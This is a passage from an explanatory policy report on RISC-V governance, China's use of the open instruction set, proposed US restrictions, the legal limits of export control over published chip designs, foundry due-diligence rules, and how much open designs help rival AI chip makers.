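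The last two rows are counts from RISC-V International's published lists. Alibaba and Tencent have members on the technical committee but not on the board, while Google and Microsoft have members on the board but not on the committee. The chair of each group works for Qualcomm, an American company.

Suppose a company wants to add commands for multiplying grids of numbers, the main calculation in AI. Unless the change is small and uncontroversial, the company first needs at least three premier or strategic members (the next tier down) to support a working group, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Development Process*. The group drafts a specification, and other members have two weeks to review it. A committee of processor architects then checks whether it is complete. Next, anyone in the world, including non-members, can comment during a 30-day review. Finally, the technical committee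 votes on the specification and the board ratifies it.

RISC-V International's *Guiding Principles* call for majority votes, rather than the consensus many standards bodies look for, so that a few objectors can't delay the work. This also limits what any one country's members can do. If everyone on the technical committee voted, the nine Chinese representatives would need three other votes to pass anything, and they could not block a proposal that the other 13 members supported.

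Not every member votes. The agenda in RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) lists three technical committee members moving to probation for not taking part enough. They were Synopsys, an American design software company; Sanechips, a Chinese company owned by the telecommunications company ZTE; and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

A company that proposes a command has to disclose what the command does and why it would be useful, but not the circuits that would carry it out. The working groups are also supposed to keep out material that someone else owns. RISC-V International's *Encumbered Information* instructs committees to look for such material in draft specifications and remove it, and staff check again before the public review.

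### Why China wants RISC-V

A Chinese company that builds processors on someone else's instruction set can lose access to it. In 2016 AMD licensed its processor technology, which uses Intel's instruction set, to a Chinese joint venture. In 2019 the United States put AMD's Chinese partner, Hygon, on the Entity List, and AMD said it would not license newer designs to the venture. In May 2019 Arm told its staff to stop dealing with Huawei, but it resumed business with the company some months later, after concluding that its main technology was British rather than American.

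In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its best server processor designs, the Neoverse V1 and V2, to Alibaba. According to a Reuters summary carried by Rappler, Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would refuse export licences because the designs performed too well. The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States, Britain and some 40 other countries coordinate restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses. They were separate from the rules on AI chips that BIS had issued two months earlier.

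Accounts of RISC-V often cite this case, which shows both the appeal and the limits of a free instruction set. Alibaba could not buy a finished processor core with years of Arm's engineering in it. RISC-V would have let Alibaba design its own core without anyone's permission, but Alibaba would still have had to do the engineering. It has been doing that work, and its research arm launched a new generation of its XuanTie RISC-V processors in February 2025 for uses such as robotics and financial services.

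Chinese officials and companies have organised a good deal of support for RISC-V:

- In 2023 nine chip designers, including Alibaba's chip unit, agreed to share their RISC-V patents.
- That year a Chinese electronics standards association set up a RISC-V committee. Its leading participants included Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, and the National University of Defense Technology, which are both on the Entity List.
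- A group of research centres whose members include Alibaba, Tencent and parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is developing processors based on RISC-V. Scientists at the academy have released one called XiangShan.
- In March 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips nationwide.

China's interest has continued through 2026. Huawei has a department that works on RISC-V standards for uses including consumer electronics, smart homes and cars, according to its representative's biography in RISC-V International's *Technical Steering Committee*. Another representative listed there leads the design of RISC-V chips for training and running AI models at Stream Computing, a Chinese company. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is adapting PyTorch, the most popular software for building AI models, to run better on RISC-V, according to its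 leader in RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026).

*World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, 2026) reports that Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning told a conference in July that American and Chinese companies were still cooperating on RISC-V. Alibaba owns the newspaper that held the conference and published the article, but the membership lists support his claim.

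Most RISC-V processors are still small ones inside other products, such as disk drives and phone components. In 2025, CSIS expected RISC-V to take at least ten years to compete with Intel's and Arm's instruction sets in mainstream consumer electronics, because it lacks their software and customer support. China can use RISC-V to protect itself against losing its licences for those instruction sets in future, but RISC-V can't yet replace them in every use.

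### What the lawmakers have proposed

In October 2023, three senior Republicans in Congress (Mike Gallagher, Michael McCaul and Marco Rubio) and a Democrat, Mark Warner, called for action on RISC-V in statements to Reuters. Gallagher wanted to require any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. McCaul said he would pursue legislation if BIS did not act, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that carried the story.

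On 1 November, eighteen members of Congress, five of them Democrats, then wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo (Nellis, 2023, *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use*). In their letter, they accept that open work on RISC-V could do a lot for the American chip industry, but they want the United States to do that work with its allies and keep China from benefiting (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They repeat Gallagher's proposal and say that the government could also require licences for work with China on other instruction sets. Through the licences, the government would be able to see who was working with China and stop transfers of expertise.

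In September 2025, Warner made a narrower proposal in a letter to the head of BIS. Warner (2025) objects that Huawei and Phytium, a Chinese processor company, had seats on RISC-V International's board although both were on the Entity List. He asks BIS to consider using its authority over "deemed exports" when American companies contribute to projects that listed companies help govern. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Whether this authority could cover work on a public standard is a difficult legal question. Warner also wants BIS to identify important open projects and give American companies guidance on joining them.

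He worries more about open technology in general than about RISC-V. His other examples include the foundation that runs PyTorch and a group that sets standards for connecting supercomputers. He finds it ironic that American companies backed such projects partly to avoid paying one another licence fees, and so helped China avoid them too.

### Does RISC-V help China get around the controls?

The lawmakers mainly object that China can use RISC-V to develop advanced chips without an American licence. China does not need a licence to use the instruction set, but this has little to do with the AI chips that the United States controls. Designers of those chips usually write their own instruction sets, so CSET concludes that RISC-V does not yet threaten the controls. Huawei, for example, wrote its own for its Ascend chips, and manufacturing and memory limit how many it can make.

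Nvidia uses RISC-V in its chips, but not in the parts that make an H100 fast. The RISC-V processors are small controllers that do jobs such as managing power and checking security. Nvidia's engineers said in October 2024 that each of its chips had between 10 and 40 of them. CSIS writes that Nvidia's "custom CUDA cores rely on the RISC-V ISA standard" (ISA is short for instruction set architecture), but CUDA cores, which do the chips' arithmetic, use Nvidia's own instruction set. CSIS itself indicates in another passage that the RISC-V processors are separate controllers.

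The 18 lawmakers give one example of a Chinese AI chip company, Biren, which they describe as "reportedly working with RISC-V technology", but they don't say what Biren does with it. If Biren uses it as Nvidia does, for small controllers, a licence requirement would inconvenience Biren only slightly. Stream Computing is a better example because it designs whole AI chips around RISC-V, but it is far smaller than Huawei.

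CSET thinks the lawmakers could have a stronger case later. BIS does not plan to raise its limits on chip speed, but ordinary processors get faster every year, so those in phones and laptops could eventually exceed the limits and need a licence for export to China. A free instruction set would then help China make its own processors.

### Does American expertise reach China through RISC-V?

Critics also say that American engineers are teaching Chinese companies through the standards process. CSIS quotes Serge Leef of DARPA, who thought RISC-V might let China "save 20 years of engineering and catch up to Western technology overnight". That is hard to believe, because companies don't hand over their circuits. CSIS's main reply to the lawmakers is that companies compete on their designs, not on the standard.

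But this does not fully answer the lawmakers, who worried about know-how as well as confidential documents. An experienced designer who argues in a meeting that a command will be slow or hard to build gives useful advice to everyone in the room. Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies learn this way. They would learn some of it anyway, because the specifications and comments are public. Chinese engineers also contribute expertise. The first set of RISC-V commands for multiplying grids of numbers came from a team at Stream Computing, which published the code, so American companies can use it too.

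### Do Chinese companies dominate RISC-V?

Warner wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies made up nearly half of the board. By November 2026, they and Chinese research institutes had 6 of the 22 seats, so either their share has fallen or he counted differently. Huawei and Phytium still have directors. Chinese members can push for the extensions they want first, and their numbers on the technical committee give them real influence there. They can't add anything to the standard in secret, because every specification goes through public review.

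Warner's proposal might change little besides who sits on the board. If Huawei and Phytium gave up their seats, American companies could contribute as before, and both Chinese companies could keep using everything the others wrote.

The 18 lawmakers also cite an estimate that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. Chip counts are a poor measure of technological strength when most of the chips are simple controllers. American companies also ship many RISC-V cores. Qualcomm had shipped over 650 million by 2025, and Nvidia expected to ship a billion.

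Finally, the lawmakers asked what Chinese dominance of RISC-V hardware would mean for the security of critical infrastructure. It is reasonable to worry about Chinese chips in power stations whichever instruction set they use, because a manufacturer could hide a back door just as easily in a chip that uses Arm's. Anyone can look for flaws in the RISC-V specification and in published designs, and some supporters argue that this makes RISC-V safer. But outsiders cannot inspect a chip in this way if its maker keeps the circuits secret.

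### What would a restriction cost?

Much of the harm from a licence requirement would fall on American companies. Jack Kang, an executive at SiFive, a California company that Asanović co-founded to sell RISC-V designs, told Reuters that it would be "like banning us from working on the internet". SiFive has a commercial interest, but CSET, which doesn't sell chips, also expects a restriction to backfire. RISC-V International could continue in Switzerland without American members, and its Chinese members would then have more influence. American start-ups might move abroad to keep taking part, and larger companies might go back to paying for an instruction set that suits them less well.

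The government made a similar mistake in 2019 when it put Huawei on the Entity List. American companies withdrew from telecommunications standards groups that included Huawei because they were unsure what they could legally say there. BIS had to write an exception so they could return, and later widened it. A licence requirement for RISC-V would go against that exception.

A restriction would be worth these drawbacks only if China's RISC-V work depended heavily on American help. CSET thinks it is unclear whether losing that help would hinder China much, given how important RISC-V is to China's plans for self-reliance.

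The Commerce Department seems to have had similar doubts. In April 2024, it told the lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and whether it could address them. It added that it would have to be careful not to harm American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V, according to South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. It has not announced a result. Warner's letter, 17 months later, repeats many of the first letter's requests, which suggests that little had happened.

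Congress has since put more effort into other controls. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of AI chips to China. All three measures are mainly about chips and chipmaking machines, not instruction sets.

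## Can export law reach a chip design that anyone can download?

US export law mostly can't reach a chip design once someone has published it. The regulations exclude published technology, and courts might well strike down an attempt to change that. The government has more power over who can turn the design into an advanced chip, because that requires design software and a foundry, and Washington can restrict access to both.

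### The exclusion for published technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated software as exported if people abroad can download it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An engineer who posted a controlled circuit description on a public website could therefore need a licence unless an exclusion applied.

The exclusion is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. A manuscript sent to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public. Material that requires a paid subscription can qualify too, as long as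 anyone may buy one. The RISC-V specification and open designs such as Rocket and NVDLA easily meet this test.

An item outside the rules needs no BIS licence, even if the person downloading it works for a company on the Entity List. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* has similar exclusions for patents, university courses and the results of fundamental research. The research exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a company gives researchers to work with, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023).

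The exclusion exists partly because foreign governments can read the same websites as everyone else, which makes controlling public information futile. The exclusion also protects science. In 1985, President Reagan signed a directive that made it national policy to leave the results of unclassified fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

Mitchell, who writes about software law, argues in *Understanding “RISC-y Business”* that the exclusion involves a trade-off, because sharing technology helps a whole field advance but shrinks the leader's advantage. He doesn't think the lawmakers who want to restrict RISC-V are simply ignorant, since a government that fears a war may reasonably accept slower progress for a bigger lead. But he thinks Congress could not repeal the whole exclusion without enormous damage to the software industry, which is why lawmakers single out RISC-V.

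The rule that exempts published information from export controls already has two narrow exceptions. One covers encryption software, although people can publish its source code if they meet certain conditions. The other covers files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to add a third for the circuit descriptions of fast AI chips, but it would probably have to defend the exception in court.

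### What stays controlled when a project is open

The exclusion covers only published material. Suppose an American engineer helped write an open processor design, and Huawei asks her in a private call how to make it faster. Huawei can download the design without a licence. But because Huawei is on the Entity List, she would generally need a licence to give it unpublished technical help, even on fairly ordinary technology. She could post the same advice on the project's public forum without a licence, even though Huawei could read it there.

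Companies can also keep private the designs they build on an open standard. An analyst quoted in The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech* said that Washington can't keep RISC-V from Chinese companies but could stop SiFive from licensing its high-performance processor cores to them. Physical layouts usually stay private too, because they contain a foundry's confidential rules. A finished chip that exceeds the speed limits needs a licence for export to China even if its whole design is published online.

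### Bernstein and the right to publish

In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict the publication of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, the department clarified that it restricted the code and the instructions but not the paper, according to the appeal opinion, which LWN republished.

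Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The government then moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules let people print code in a book but not post it online. Patel ruled against those rules too, writing that the exception for print "makes little or no sense and is untenable", according to MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

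An appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they made scientists get permission before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, such as a firm deadline for decisions and a right to challenge them in court. Prior restraint is the legal term for stopping speech before it happens.

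*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The appeals court had held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it withdrew that opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and that decision still binds federal courts in four states.

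This protection also doesn't rule out every restriction. The Bernstein court stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999). In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

These cases would probably give the strongest protection to an instruction set. The RISC-V specification, for example, is mostly English text and tables, and a court would struggle to distinguish it from a textbook.

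Like software source code, circuit descriptions have a fairly strong claim to count as expression. Engineers write them in programming languages, read one another's and use them to teach. According to Internet Library, the dissenting judge in Bernstein thought source code was mainly a functional tool, not expression. That objection has less force for circuits, because an encryption program can run minutes after someone downloads it, while a circuit description does nothing until a company spends months and a lot of money turning it into a chip.

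A physical layout would be the easiest to restrict. It consists of the coordinates of billions of shapes, which people rarely read for ideas, and it is close to an instruction to a machine, like the gun files.

Congress could also write a better law than the rules Bernstein defeated. The law could set a clear speed threshold and a deadline for decisions, and let designers appeal to a court, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 now largely prevents. This would fix two of the three faults, but designers would still need permission to publish.

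Courts have allowed the government to block publication only in extreme cases. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information. An AI chip design is much less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb, and copies of it would be just as hard to contain as the bomb information was.

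### Other ways to restrict open chip work

The government could instead restrict the people who work on open chips. CSET thinks BIS's only clear option is to limit Americans' activities, since it can't stop a Swiss organisation from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members. The lawmakers asked for roughly this in their letters. There is a precedent, since BIS already limits what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip plants.

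The 2018 act also lets BIS regulate Americans' activities only in connection with particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military or intelligence services. BIS would have to argue that work on a standard found in disk drives and phones is closely enough connected to one of these. If it succeeded, American engineers would leave the working groups, but Chinese companies could still download every specification.

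Deemed-export rules, which Senator Mark Warner has asked BIS to consider using, would achieve even less. They don't apply to public drafts, and private technical help to Huawei already needs a licence. Tightening them would mostly make it harder for American chip companies to employ Chinese engineers.

BIS would also have to deal with the exemption for standards bodies that it wrote after listing Huawei. In June 2020 it allowed companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei to develop a standard, and in 2022 it extended this to other listed companies. The current regulations exclude information released for what BIS calls a "standards-related activity". The exemption applies only if members intend to publish the resulting standard, and RISC-V International publishes its standards.

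If BIS withdrew the exemption for RISC-V, lawyers for American companies would have to decide which remarks in a meeting with Huawei were already public. Many companies would probably stay away from these meetings, as they did from telecommunications groups in 2019.

Moving to Switzerland gave RISC-V International less protection from US export law than is often supposed, because the law covers items of American origin wherever they are. Contributions from engineers in California are exempt because the law excludes published material. If BIS repealed that exclusion for RISC-V, it could punish Americans who contributed without a licence, but it would have little power over Chinese or European engineers.

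Most specifications combine work from several countries. US law can cover foreign technology sent to China if controlled American technology makes up more than 25 percent of its value, but it's unclear how to value the American share of a free standard. The US government could also ask Switzerland to impose its own restrictions, but Switzerland takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists exempt technology in the public domain.

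Finally, the government could use sanctions, which ban dealings with particular people or companies rather than exports of particular technologies. Ron Oleynik, an export lawyer, told The China Project that restricting RISC-V "goes against the entire U.S. export control regime" but that Washington might try sanctions. Sanctions could end a Chinese company's private dealings with American designers. But the main sanctions law bars the president from restricting the exchange of publications and other information, a limit that two federal judges partly relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A sanctioned company could therefore almost certainly keep reading the RISC-V specifications.

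### Controls on design software

The published exclusion doesn't cover commercial design software, because vendors restrict who may use and copy it. Since 2022 BIS has required licences for software specialised for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses in its 2-nanometre process. Chinese foundries can't yet mass-produce these transistors, so the control will matter more later.

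In December 2024 BIS also clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program. A Chinese designer may already have a copy of the software but still need a new key when the old one expires. If BIS controls the key, it can cut off the designer's access without recovering the copy.

The broadest restriction, the 2025 licence requirement for selling design software to China, lasted about five weeks, from late May until BIS dropped it on 2 July as part of the deal over rare earths. Customers with valid keys could keep using much of the software they had, so the episode is weak evidence of what a long ban would do. That October, President Trump threatened controls on "any and all critical software" after China tightened its rare earth rules, but he dropped the threat in the truce that followed.

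A long ban on chip design software would probably hurt Chinese designers badly at first, especially on new process nodes. But Washington has used these controls mainly to bargain, which gives Chinese companies time and a strong reason to move to local software. Some design software, such as OpenROAD, is free to download and falls under the exclusion for published software, although commercial tools are much better for advanced chips.

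### The foundry presumption

Foundries are easier to control than chip designs, because only a few can make advanced chips and they depend on American machines. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was subject to export controls, after dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in Huawei's chips.

The presumption covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process, and chips with non-planar transistors, according to the law firm WSGR. The foundry must assume that the chip is fast enough to fall into the stricter category, 3A090.a, and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. So a company can't escape the presumption just by calling its product a phone chip.

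ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. Designers can get "approved" status from BIS, and some have had "authorised" status, which BIS created mainly as a stopgap for companies in friendly countries. The November 2026 rule left designers from higher-risk countries only one of the three routes.

| Evidence that the chip is not controlled | Designers from higher-risk countries | Other designers |
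|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's speed and density are below the 3A090.a limits | Open | Open |
| The foundry packages the chip itself and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed | Open |
| A packaging company approved by BIS attests to the same limit | Closed | Open |

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article on the effects for South Korean companies, reports that a designer counts as higher-risk if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore or one of the other four countries the same rule singled out. The two routes are closed to these designers. Small designers without approved status had relied on them. According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and splitting their designs into chips that stayed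 under the transistor limit.

The transistor limit was a poor test of speed. Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors. A version with 30 billion and a proportionally smaller die would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,760 and the same performance density as the A100, and together those figures would put it in 3A090.a. With slightly fewer transistors, it could still have passed the foundry's check if nobody there knew its real speed.

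In 2025, a chip presumed to be controlled needed a licence for export to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule also repealed that worldwide requirement, so the presumption now matters mainly for chips going to countries or companies to which exports require a licence.

### A free design at a Taiwanese foundry

Suppose a start-up in Singapore downloads an open design for a small AI chip and wants TSMC to make 20,000 of them on its 7-nanometre process. The start-up has neither approved nor authorised status. Each chip has a die area of 150 square millimetres and performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 800, half the lowest limit in the rules.

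1. The start-up downloads the design. It needs no licence, because the design is public.
2. It adapts the circuits and produces a layout with commercial design software, which a company in Singapore can normally buy without applying to BIS.
3. It sends the layout to TSMC. Because the process is newer than 16 nanometres, TSMC must presume that this is a controlled data-centre chip.
4. The start-up offers a datasheet with the true TPP. This doesn't overcome the presumption, because BIS has not approved or authorised the company.
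5. Before 19 November 2026, TSMC could have counted transistors instead. Its process fits about 91 million into a square millimetre, so the chip has at most 13.7 billion, well under the limit. TSMC could have packaged the chips in Taiwan and shipped them.
6. Now the start-up's location rules this out. TSMC needs a BIS licence to deliver the chips to Singapore, even if everybody involved knows they are too slow to be controlled.

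The start-up could ask BIS to approve it as a designer, or move to an older process that the presumption doesn't cover. But TSMC's 28-nanometre process fits only about a sixth as many transistors into the same area, so the die would grow to roughly 900 square millimetres. Lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres in a single piece, so the start-up would have to simplify the design or split it across several dies.

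A start-up in Zurich with the same chip could still rely on the transistor count, unless its ultimate parent company was in one of the higher-risk countries. In both cities, the rules would treat a free design the same way as a secret one with the same specifications.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. It generally limits these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The approved designers include Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China. According to one of Reuters' sources, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, so the change should significantly reduce their computing power.

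The rule also affects many chips that have little to do with AI models. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists phones, televisions and cars among the products at risk. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that the rule has affected Xiaomi's phone processors and that Samsung has stopped shipments to ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit. Industry sources expect BIS to license ordinary phone chips eventually, but the makers of those chips may face delays.

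Shell companies could still get around the presumption by hiding who owns them. TSMC now checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Europe, Japan or the United States. These checks should make a repeat of the Sophgo case harder to organise, though a foundry can't investigate owners as thoroughly as a government can.

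The presumption is much less effective inside China. A Chinese company can take an open design to SMIC, which has little reason to enforce American rules against its own customers. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably broken US rules in making its Ascend chips, and that anyone who used them risked penalties, but Chinese companies kept buying them. The United States has to rely on restricting the machines, spare parts and memory needed for advanced chips made at SMIC.

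## How much would an open design help a rival build AI chips?

An open design would help China's AI chip industry only a little today, because the industry mainly lacks memory and good manufacturing, which a design can't supply. If Nvidia published the complete design of the H100, Huawei could perhaps get a third more arithmetic from the same silicon. Open designs are more useful to start-ups, which can use them to skip years of work. They would also help China more if it could get all the dies and memory it wanted.

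### A simple model

An AI chip needs a working processor die and a set of memory stacks, so a country can't make more chips than the scarcer of the two allows. If each chip has one die, then:

total computing power = min(good dies, memory sets) × performance per chip

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. In an invented example, a country's foundries process 10,000 wafers a year with 60 dies on each, and 40 percent of the dies work, which gives 240,000 working dies. If the country has memory for only 150,000 chips, it makes 150,000 chips and has 90,000 working dies left over.

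| Change | Good dies | Memory sets | Performance per chip | Total, in original chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| 60 percent of dies work | 360,000 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| 20 percent better design | 240,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 | 180,000 |
| Twice as much memory | 240,000 | 300,000 | 1 | 240,000 |
| Better design and twice as much memory | 240,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 | 288,000 |

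The better design adds the equivalent of 30,000 chips, while doubling the memory adds 90,000. Better manufacturing adds nothing at first, because the country already has more dies than it can use.

A 20 percent better design always adds 20 percent to a country's total computing power, whichever part is scarce. Design becomes the main limit when a country has plenty of dies and memory but poor chip designs. If the country could make a million chips, each a tenth as fast as Nvidia's, copying Nvidia's design would multiply its computing power by ten. Many start-ups that can order from TSMC are in roughly this position. China would be too if its foundries and memory makers caught up before its designers did.

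The model leaves out that a design can also change how much memory and silicon each chip needs. Huawei's Ascend 950PR eased China's memory shortage this way. In the example, a design that worked as well with half the memory would raise output to 240,000 chips, the same as doubling the memory supply. But Nvidia can buy the best memory in the world and designs its chips accordingly, so its designs are a poor guide to designing chips without it.

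### Open processor cores in China

General-purpose processors are the best test so far, because Chinese companies already sell some that use open designs. Such a processor contains several cores, each able to run a program on its own. The best-known open core is the Chinese Academy of Sciences' XiangShan. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *XiangShan*, present it as "the Linux of processor" and list a 5-nanometre AI chip among the products that use it.

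Engineers often use SPEC CPU2006, an old set of test programs, to compare cores. They divide the score by the clock speed in gigahertz (billions of ticks per second), which removes much of the advantage a core gets from being made in a better factory.

| Core | Points per gigahertz | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| XiangShan, second generation | about 10 | Measured on a test chip |
| SpacemiT X100 | 9 | Company's forecast |
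| XiangShan, third generation | 14.7 to 16.7 | Simulation, 2024 |
| Leading Chinese open core, presumably XiangShan | 14.78 | Eight-core test, 2026 |
| Chinese commercial cores | 15 to 18 | Industry figures, 2026 |

The last two rows come from 虎嗅网's *英伟达CPU压境，中国RISC-V迎战* (2026), an article on Chinese RISC-V processors. Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026) gives 16.5 for the newest XiangShan, a figure from state-backed media. Notebookcheck reports that XiangShan's leaders claim to be within about 8 percent of Arm's Neoverse N2, but Arm has since released faster cores. Anyone can download a core that is, by this measure, nearly as good as the ones Chinese companies sell.

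XiangShan cores look less impressive in an actual product than in simulation. In October 2026 the Chinese company SpacemiT announced the V100, a server processor it launched with the XiangShan team. According to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026), only 6 of its 46 cores are XiangShan cores, and they run at up to 2.1 gigahertz. The XiangShan team had simulated them at 3 gigahertz, and the V100's 12-nanometre process is probably the main reason for the difference. At 14.78 points per gigahertz, the lower speed would cut a core's score from about 44 to 31.

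The other 40 cores are SpacemiT's own X100s, which it also developed from an open design, Alibaba's OpenC910, according to heise's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China*. SpacemiT expected an X100 to score 22.5 points at 2.5 gigahertz. Tom's Hardware compared this with 24.1 for a core in the Xeon E5520, which Intel introduced in 2009.

### Did open designs save China 20 years?

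DARPA's Serge Leef, quoted by CSIS, warned that RISC-V could save China 20 years of engineering and let it catch up overnight. SpacemiT's experience is a fair test of that warning. In a radio report carried by WRVO (2026), CSET analyst Jacob Feldgoise gave the usual reply that sharing the standard is "not handing them a finished product or a finished design". That is true of the instruction set, but not of XiangShan and OpenC910, which are finished designs.

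Leef was right that open hardware can save a newcomer a lot of time. SpacemiT's founder, Chen Zhijian, said the V100 took about three years and that the company developed its key technology itself, according to 证券日报's *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (2026), an article on China's open chip industry. A young company would have struggled to design two server cores from nothing in that time. But the work still took years, and most of the V100's cores are no faster than a good core from 2009. Chinese organisations published both designs, so American secrecy would not have stopped SpacemiT from using them.

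Part of the remaining gap comes from design. In *Great Expectations*, Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tested the X100 core, in another SpacemiT chip, against Grace, an Nvidia server processor with Arm cores. Each Grace core can do 55.3 billion high-precision operations per second, compared with 17.6 billion for an X100. Grace's clock is about 1.6 times as fast, and clock speed depends partly on the factory. Each Grace core also does twice as many operations per clock tick, which is a design choice. In one test of memory speed, a Grace core moved data about 14 times as fast as an X100. Nassyr and colleagues conclude that the gap goes beyond clock speed and manufacturing, though they expect it to close.

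Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, tested the SG2044, a 64-core RISC-V processor from Sophgo, the company that ordered dies from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's chips. On several tasks, the SG2044 was 8 to 15 times slower than Grace and an Intel Xeon. The researchers attributed this to its narrower arithmetic units and its 12-nanometre process.

But the SG2044 did well at generating text with a language model, a task that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. It produced 17.4 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 14.0 for the Intel system, and used less energy per token than either of the other processors. All three are general-purpose processors, and a real AI chip would be much faster, but the result suggests that a mediocre design can be good enough when memory speed is the limit.

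Chinese RISC-V companies report the kind of shortage the model predicts. 证券日报 calls production capacity their most pressing problem. Some companies at a trade fair in Shenzhen in October 2026 had designs and buyers but too little production capacity. They had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 60,000 units ordered, because foundries give priority to bigger customers.

### Chips made with free tools

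A rival that lost access to American design software could still use free tools, but no one has yet used them to make anything close to an AI chip. The largest processor made entirely with open designs and open tools is Basilisk, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) report in *Basilisk* that it can run Linux and measures 34 square millimetres. It has 2.7 million gate equivalents, or very roughly 11 million transistors, while the H100 has about 7,000 times as many.

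Basilisk runs at 62 megahertz at its normal voltage, about a fortieth of the V100's top speed, mostly because it is made with a 130-nanometre process that was new around 2001. To separate the effect of the design tools from that of the process, Sauter and colleagues measured the length of a clock tick by how many gates a signal could pass through in that time. Basilisk's tick was 51 gates long, compared with 46 for a similar chip made with commercial tools, so the free tools reduced speed by only about 10 percent.

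The tools are also improving quickly. The team's changes made the circuits 2.3 times as fast as those from the previous open method and shrank the logic by more than a third.

But these results come from an old process whose design rules are public. Foundries share the rules for their advanced processes only with customers who promise secrecy, so volunteers can't easily adapt free tools to them. Sauter and colleagues say open tools still lag behind commercial ones, and the gap is likely to be wider for a 5-nanometre chip with billions of transistors, where small errors in timing and power add up. A Chinese foundry could give its rules to a domestic toolmaker, which would help China more than anything volunteers can publish.

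### Open AI accelerators

Few companies that promote their AI chips as open have published the circuits that do the arithmetic, and none of the published circuits comes close to a leading chip.

Nvidia built NVDLA, a true open design, to recognise images in devices such as cars and cameras. The largest standard version does 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers. At 1 gigahertz, its TPP is about 33, less than 1/400 of the H100's.

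A designer could put hundreds of copies of NVDLA on one die, but the result would not be equivalent to an H100. The copies would all need data at once, and most would sit idle unless the designer also built fast connections, large shared memories and a way to divide up the work. NVDLA doesn't include these, and they are the hard part of designing a big AI chip.

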